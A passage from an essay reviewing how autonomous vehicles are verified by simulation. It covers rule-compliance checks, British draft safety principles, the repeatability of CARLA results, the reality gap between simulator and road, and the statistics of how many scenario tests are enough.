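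Other rules, which Harper and colleagues call "cognitive rules", depend on what the driver is thinking. Rule 166 is an example, because it depends on the driver's doubt, which a monitor outside the vehicle can't observe. The engineer can substitute something measurable, such as whether the AV could see far enough to finish overtaking, and for an AV this may be an improvement. But the substitute is a new rule, and someone should check that it has the same purpose as the old one.

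Driving rules also vary by jurisdiction. The Highway Code covers Great Britain, and Northern Ireland has a separate version based on it, according to Cycling UK. The overtaking and distance rules that Esterle and colleagues formalised assume that traffic drives on the right. The method should work in another country, but the assertions have to be written and reviewed again.

The most serious objection to these checks is that some harmful driving breaks no specific rule. The Highway Code was written for people, who already know that a child may run after a ball that rolls into the road. It didn't have to list everything of that kind, so a machine can satisfy its rules without having that knowledge. Adding assertions helps only with the gaps that someone has noticed.

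Chance and Eder (2022) later proposed combining simulation with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model of the system meets a requirement. This would help with situations that the tests didn't cover, but only for requirements that someone had written down.

Rule compliance therefore looks like a good minimum for an AV, with sensible exceptions, but a poor definition of safety. A failed check gives the developer something specific to investigate, but passing every check shows only that the AV broke none of the checked rules in the situations tested.

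### What British regulators want

British law treats obeying the rules and being safe as separate requirements. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" only if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains the ten draft principles for judging safety that the government published for consultation in June 2026. The first is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code.

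The Bristol method fits that principle well. It would also suit the ninth principle, which restricts a vehicle to the conditions it was designed for, since a geospatial query can check whether the AV has left its permitted area. The third is much harder to automate because it requires "contextually appropriate" action to avoid or minimise harm from hazards, and an engineer would have to decide what is appropriate in each context. Other principles cover predictable behaviour, emergency services and people at particular risk in a collision, and an AV could fall short on these even if it met every specific rule in the Highway Code.

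The overall standard is a "careful and competent" human driver, which is also the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The department considers this a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. Participants in its workshops moderately supported the standard but often found the phrase ambiguous. They tended to explain it by describing behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and the department does the same in its draft.

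The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. British deployments will be too small for some time to show whether a developer has met such a target. This is the mileage problem that Kalra and Paddock described, and it makes checks on behaviour more valuable, because a regulator can use them before a fleet exists. Two government agencies have already adapted the driving examiners' framework to assess AVs, initially for commercial pilots.

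None of the ten principles is in force yet. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put a final version before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The transport technology body ITS UK backed the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). A United Nations regulation that could take effect in early 2027 would also require manufacturers to present a structured safety case and have their test methods, including simulations, evaluated.

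## How far the simulated results can be trusted

An automatic check can use only the positions the simulator reports. Suppose the AV leaves a cyclist 1.6 m when overtaking, then 1.4 m on an exact repeat. The same software has passed and then failed the Highway Code's 1.5 m minimum, and the engineer can't tell which result to believe. Even if the simulator gave 1.6 m every time, the gap on a real road might be different. A correct result also covers only one situation, so the engineer has to decide how many tests are enough.

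### Does the same test give the same result?

In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) checked whether CARLA repeats a simulation exactly. CARLA runs on a game engine, and game developers care more about smooth, fast graphics than about exact repetition, because a player won't notice if a car ends up a few centimetres from where it was last time.

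The group ran each of six T-junction scenarios 1,000 times. The vehicles and pedestrians followed fixed routes, so nothing should have changed between runs. The group also ran other software alongside the simulator to load the computer to as much as 95% of its capacity.

The group reports its results as deviation, the square root of the simulation variance. Deviation measures how widely a road user's position at a given moment spreads around its average across repeated runs. The group took the largest deviation for any road user at any moment and accepted values up to 1 cm. A tolerance of 1 m would be too coarse to tell a collision from a near miss, while a trillionth of a metre would reject runs over trivial computational noise.

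| Scenario | Worst deviation, all data | Worst deviation, restricted data |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, one vehicle hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Effectively zero |
| Two pedestrians, no collision | Effectively zero | Effectively zero |
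| Two pedestrians collide | Effectively zero | Effectively zero |

"Effectively zero" here means less than a billionth of a centimetre. The restricted data exclude runs in which the computer was above 75% load, and all data from after a collision.

In simulations with only pedestrians, their paths repeat almost exactly from run to run, even when they bump into each other. Vehicles' paths repeat less closely, and both collisions and computer load contribute. When a vehicle hits something, the engine does extra physics calculations, and the paths afterwards vary by more than 1 cm even when the computer is lightly loaded. Without a collision, the vehicles stay within tolerance until the load passes about 75%. The group suspects that a busy computer runs the simulator's tasks in a different order or at different times. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation but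 didn't remove it. The engine's own settings for more repeatable behaviour made no significant difference.

The effects of a collision can also spread. In the scenario with the 59 cm deviation, one car hits the pedestrian after about 6 seconds, and its path varies from then on. About 5 seconds later, the other car's path starts to vary too, although it hit nothing. A tester who discarded only the data for the colliding car would keep bad data for the other one.

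An early trial shows why the group reports the worst case. Of 1,000 runs, 997 agreed almost perfectly and three were out by more than about 10 cm. An average would hide those three, and any of them could be the run in which the AV appears to miss a pedestrian. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have a 74% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰) of seeing no error that large.

The group's measure isn't quite as strict as it sounds, though. It picks out the worst moment and the worst road user, but the deviation is itself a kind of average over the repeats. If three runs in 1,000 put a car 10 cm away from where the other 997 put it, the deviation is

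√(0.003 × 0.997) × 10 cm ≈ 0.55 cm

which is within the tolerance. Anyone using the method should also look at the largest error in any single run.

Keeping the load at or below 75% and discarding everything after the first collision reduces the worst deviation to 0.98 cm, which only just passes. If the assertion is that the AV must avoid a collision, discarding the rest loses little, because the AV has already hit someone. But it rules out testing whether the AV stops after a crash or hits someone else.

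Chance and colleagues used one desktop computer and an old version of CARLA (0.9.6), and they warn that the figures may not apply to other systems. Their simulations also had no AV controller, since every vehicle only followed its route. They recommend treating the controller as a further source of variation.

The fixed routes also leave out the group's own test agents. A centimetre's difference in the AV's position could make a proximity pedestrian set off one step earlier, and the two runs would then differ by far more than a centimetre.

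Later studies suggest that the problem is general and persistent:

- Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran complete driving systems in CARLA. Fixing the seed did not make a run repeatable, so they allowed for run-to-run variation when they compared the systems.
- Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, looked for "flaky" tests, which can pass or fail with no change to the software. About a third of their CARLA scenarios were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). In a follow-up that added a second simulator, MetaDrive, Osikowicz and colleagues put the share at 43.6%.
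- Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found flaky results to be common across two simulators and five driving-system set-ups.
- *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 30 repeats of an identical simulation. The results varied even without sensor noise, partly because computation times varied, which fits the Bristol finding about load.

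These aren't strict replications, because the scenarios and measures differ. But the 2021 result would be hard to dismiss as a quirk of one old version.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running each test in more than one simulator and putting more trust in the results on which they agree. This should help with random variation, but it helps less if the simulators model the road incorrectly in the same way.

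### Does the simulator match the road?

The CARLA study measured only repeatability, and a perfectly repeatable simulator can still be inaccurate. Suppose the simulated tyres grip too well, so that the AV always stops from 20 mph in 10 m when a real one needs 12 m. Every repeat of a test with a pedestrian 11 m ahead would end in a pass, but on the road the car would hit the pedestrian.

The reality gap is the difference between simulator and road. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) review 235 studies of this gap and distinguish false confidence, where the simulator misses failures that would occur in reality, from false alarms, where it produces failures that wouldn't. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence can allow a vehicle with a dangerous fault onto the road.

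Of the 235 studies, 179 try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but this doesn't show that the remaining gap is small enough to ignore. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that a discrepancy matters when it changes how the AV behaves and, as a result, the verdict. A more realistic camera image may change neither, whereas a small timing error may turn a pass into a fail if the AV brakes at the last moment. They want more paired tests, in which the same vehicle faces the same scenario in simulation and in reality, and the testers report how often the verdicts disagree and in which direction. Already, 132 studies make some direct comparison with reality, but only eight report how often the vehicle passed, failed or had to hand over control.

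The survey is more discouraging for the Bristol method than for simulation in general. Only 12 of the studies address the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, compared with 56 on camera perception. Pedestrians make the Bristol tests demanding, so accurately simulated brakes and cameras won't help much if the pedestrians step out in ways that real people rarely do.

One possible way to judge whether a simulator is close enough to reality is to estimate the failure rate both on the road and in simulation, and accept the simulator only if the two estimates are close with high confidence. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose this in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025). The lead author works at the University of Warwick, and two of the others, Peter Popov and Lorenzo Strigini, are software reliability researchers at City St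 George's, University of London.

In an invented example, "failure" means a near miss. An AV has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulations (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the road and simulated rates are within two percentage points of each other. The observed difference is 1.15 points with a standard error of about 0.88, which gives only 83% confidence, so the simulator does not pass. Running more simulations raises the confidence to 91%, which is still too low. The simulator passes only after the developers improve it.

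The example shows that running more tests shrinks the random error but does not reduce the simulator's bias. The comparison is also crude, because two percentage points is more than half of the rate the tester is trying to estimate. For rarer failures, 500 road scenarios would probably contain none, and Zhao and colleagues say that a small sample could then lead testers to accept a bad simulator. Matching rates may also come from different failures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that trust has to rest partly on other evidence, such as the quality of the physics models.

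Regulators now have a common procedure for assessing that sort of evidence. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November 2026 on ISO/PAS 34506:2026, from the International Organization for Standardization. The standard covers how the simulation environment performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it. Siddartha Khastgir of Warwick, who also worked on the Five AI report, co-led the project. The standard can support a manufacturer's evidence under UN Regulation 185, on automated driving, but doesn't replace that regulation's requirements.

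Measurements like those from the CARLA study would fit under performance, and a rule about computer load would fit under use, but neither would close the gap in pedestrian behaviour.

### How many tests are enough?

Even with a perfect simulator, the share of staged tests that an AV fails is not its failure rate on the road. The missing number is how often the staged situation occurs in real driving:

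failures per mile = step-outs per mile × chance of failure per step-out

Suppose an AV fails once in every 1,000 times someone steps out in front of it. If someone steps out every 10,000 miles, the AV fails once per 10 million miles. If someone steps out every 100,000 miles, it fails once per 100 million. The risk per mile differs by a factor of ten, even though the vehicle and the test results are the same. A total failure rate would also have to include failures involving junctions, cyclists, roadworks and everything else.

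The pedestrian experiment provides neither number on the right-hand side. Its 85.5% for proximity pedestrians is the share of simulated runs that produced the test situation. If the same AV, with its one failure per 1,000 step-outs, went through 10,000 runs with each kind of pedestrian, the testers would see about nine failures with proximity pedestrians and about six with constrained random ones. The AV would be no more dangerous in the first set, but it would have had more chances to fail.

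More chances are still useful, because they shorten the testing. The formula behind the 275 million miles applies here too. To be 95% confident that the AV fails less than once in 1,000 step-outs, a tester needs

ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

step-outs without a failure. That takes about 3,500 runs with proximity pedestrians and 5,350 with constrained random ones. On the road, at one step-out every 10,000 miles, it would take 30 million miles.

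This huge saving depends on the simulated step-outs being a fair sample of real ones. Proximity pedestrians don't provide one, because they all step out when the AV comes within the same distance, so three thousand of their step-outs nearly repeat one situation and are much weaker evidence than three thousand varied ones.

Zhao and colleagues make the statistical criticism in general form. Divide everything the AV might meet into types of scenario. Its overall chance of failure in a randomly chosen scenario is then

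θ = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + … + θₙpₙ

where θᵢ is the chance of failure in type i and pᵢ is that type's share of real driving. Scenario tests can estimate each θᵢ, provided the testers account for how they picked the cases within each type. They can't supply the shares, which also change as new roads and roadworks appear. Nor does coverage fill the hole. A tester may exercise every type on the list and still not know the risk that remains, so coverage alone gives no principled point at which to stop.

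They also question whether scenario testing is always better at finding faults, which is the usual defence of it. Take a fault that causes a failure in one of every 10,000 scenarios drawn at random from real driving. The chance that it survives 10,000 tests depends on how well the tests aim at it:

| How the tester picks scenarios | Chance that one test reveals the fault | Chance that the fault survives 10,000 tests |
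|---|---|---|
| At random from real driving | 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| Aimed at the right situations | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% |
| Aimed at the wrong situations | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

If testers split their effort evenly between types of scenario, they do well at finding faults in rare types but badly at finding faults in common ones. People stepping into the road are rare per mile driven, so this scenario favours the Bristol agents.

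Some faults are also barely worth finding because they so rarely cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of IBM software in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of those may improve safety less than fixing one fault that ordinary driving would reveal.

The criticism, that neither testing by scenario nor testing by miles driven is always better, seems correct and fairly modest. Eder and the other contributors to the Five AI report had already conceded the point about overall failure rates. A developer therefore also needs data on real driving to say how often each situation arises.

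Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, objects to how regulators handle this uncertainty. The article examines EU Regulation 2022/1426, Europe's first type-approval framework for automated driving, under which authorities approve a vehicle design before it goes on the market. Because laboratory tests can't fully verify how these vehicles will behave, the regulation limits where they may drive, uses scenarios to test their overall behaviour, and relies more on road testing and on surveillance after sale. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that the public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

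Some reliance on evidence from vehicles in service looks unavoidable if nobody can drive enough miles before launch. That reliance is a reason to start with small fleets and not to treat approval as proof of safety.

### The group's proposals

Eder had worked on the problem of sufficiency before either criticism appeared. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) proposes testing the software in two stages. First, engineers test each module with a "complete" set of tests, which means that, under stated assumptions, every correct version of the module passes all of them and every faulty version fails at least one.

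This sounds impossible for a module with infinitely many inputs, and the trick is to group the inputs. The paper's example is the controller of a driverless freight train, which can accelerate, coast or brake. The train's position can be any number, but the controller cares mainly about where the train would stop if it started braking in the next cycle:

- More than 200 m short of its destination, it may accelerate.
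- Within 200 m, it may not accelerate further.
- At the destination or beyond, it must brake.

Engineers can group the infinite range of values into a few classes, build a finite model of how the controller moves between states, generate a complete set of tests for that model, and run them with actual values from each class. The guarantee of completeness depends on assumptions, such as how many states the code can have, which engineers would check by analysing the source code.

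The second stage tests the whole system, partly on the real vehicle and partly in many parallel simulations. The agents now coordinate the tests and, while the tests are running, steer them towards parts of the model that earlier tests missed. Because the system model is linked to the module models, engineers can calculate how much of the software's logic the system tests have exercised.

The idea is attractive because it would give testers a better-founded measure of coverage than counting scenarios. But this is a position paper with no vehicle trial, and a train on a track is a much simpler case than a car in a street. The method suits software with a clear finite model, so it's difficult to see how it would handle a neural network that has to recognise pedestrians. Eder and colleagues also accept that someone must justify treating the simulations as stand-ins for the real system. Even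 with full coverage of the logic, testers still wouldn't know how often the AV will fail on the road.

A year later, *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022), which Chance and Eder co-wrote, set out a plan in which simulation and formal verification check each other. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, but usually establishes one property at a time. A physical test is realistic, but covers only the conditions on the day. Simulation falls between the two in both realism and coverage.

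They suggest using the proofs to choose the simulations. Testers would concentrate on the limits of a proof's assumptions, such as those about road layout or traffic, and on situations where two separately proven rules require different actions. One of their examples is the rule against joining a road until there is a large enough gap. In their simplified version, a gap is safe if the free space is longer than the car. Read literally, that ignores how fast the next vehicle is approaching, so a proof could be valid and the manoeuvre still dangerous. A simulation with a fast lorry would expose the problem.

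This gives testers a better reason for picking a scenario than hoping it will be difficult. However, it was a plan, with no experiment to show that it finds more faults. Schwammberger and colleagues say that testers must also check the simulator against physical test data, and they left integrating physical testing for future work.
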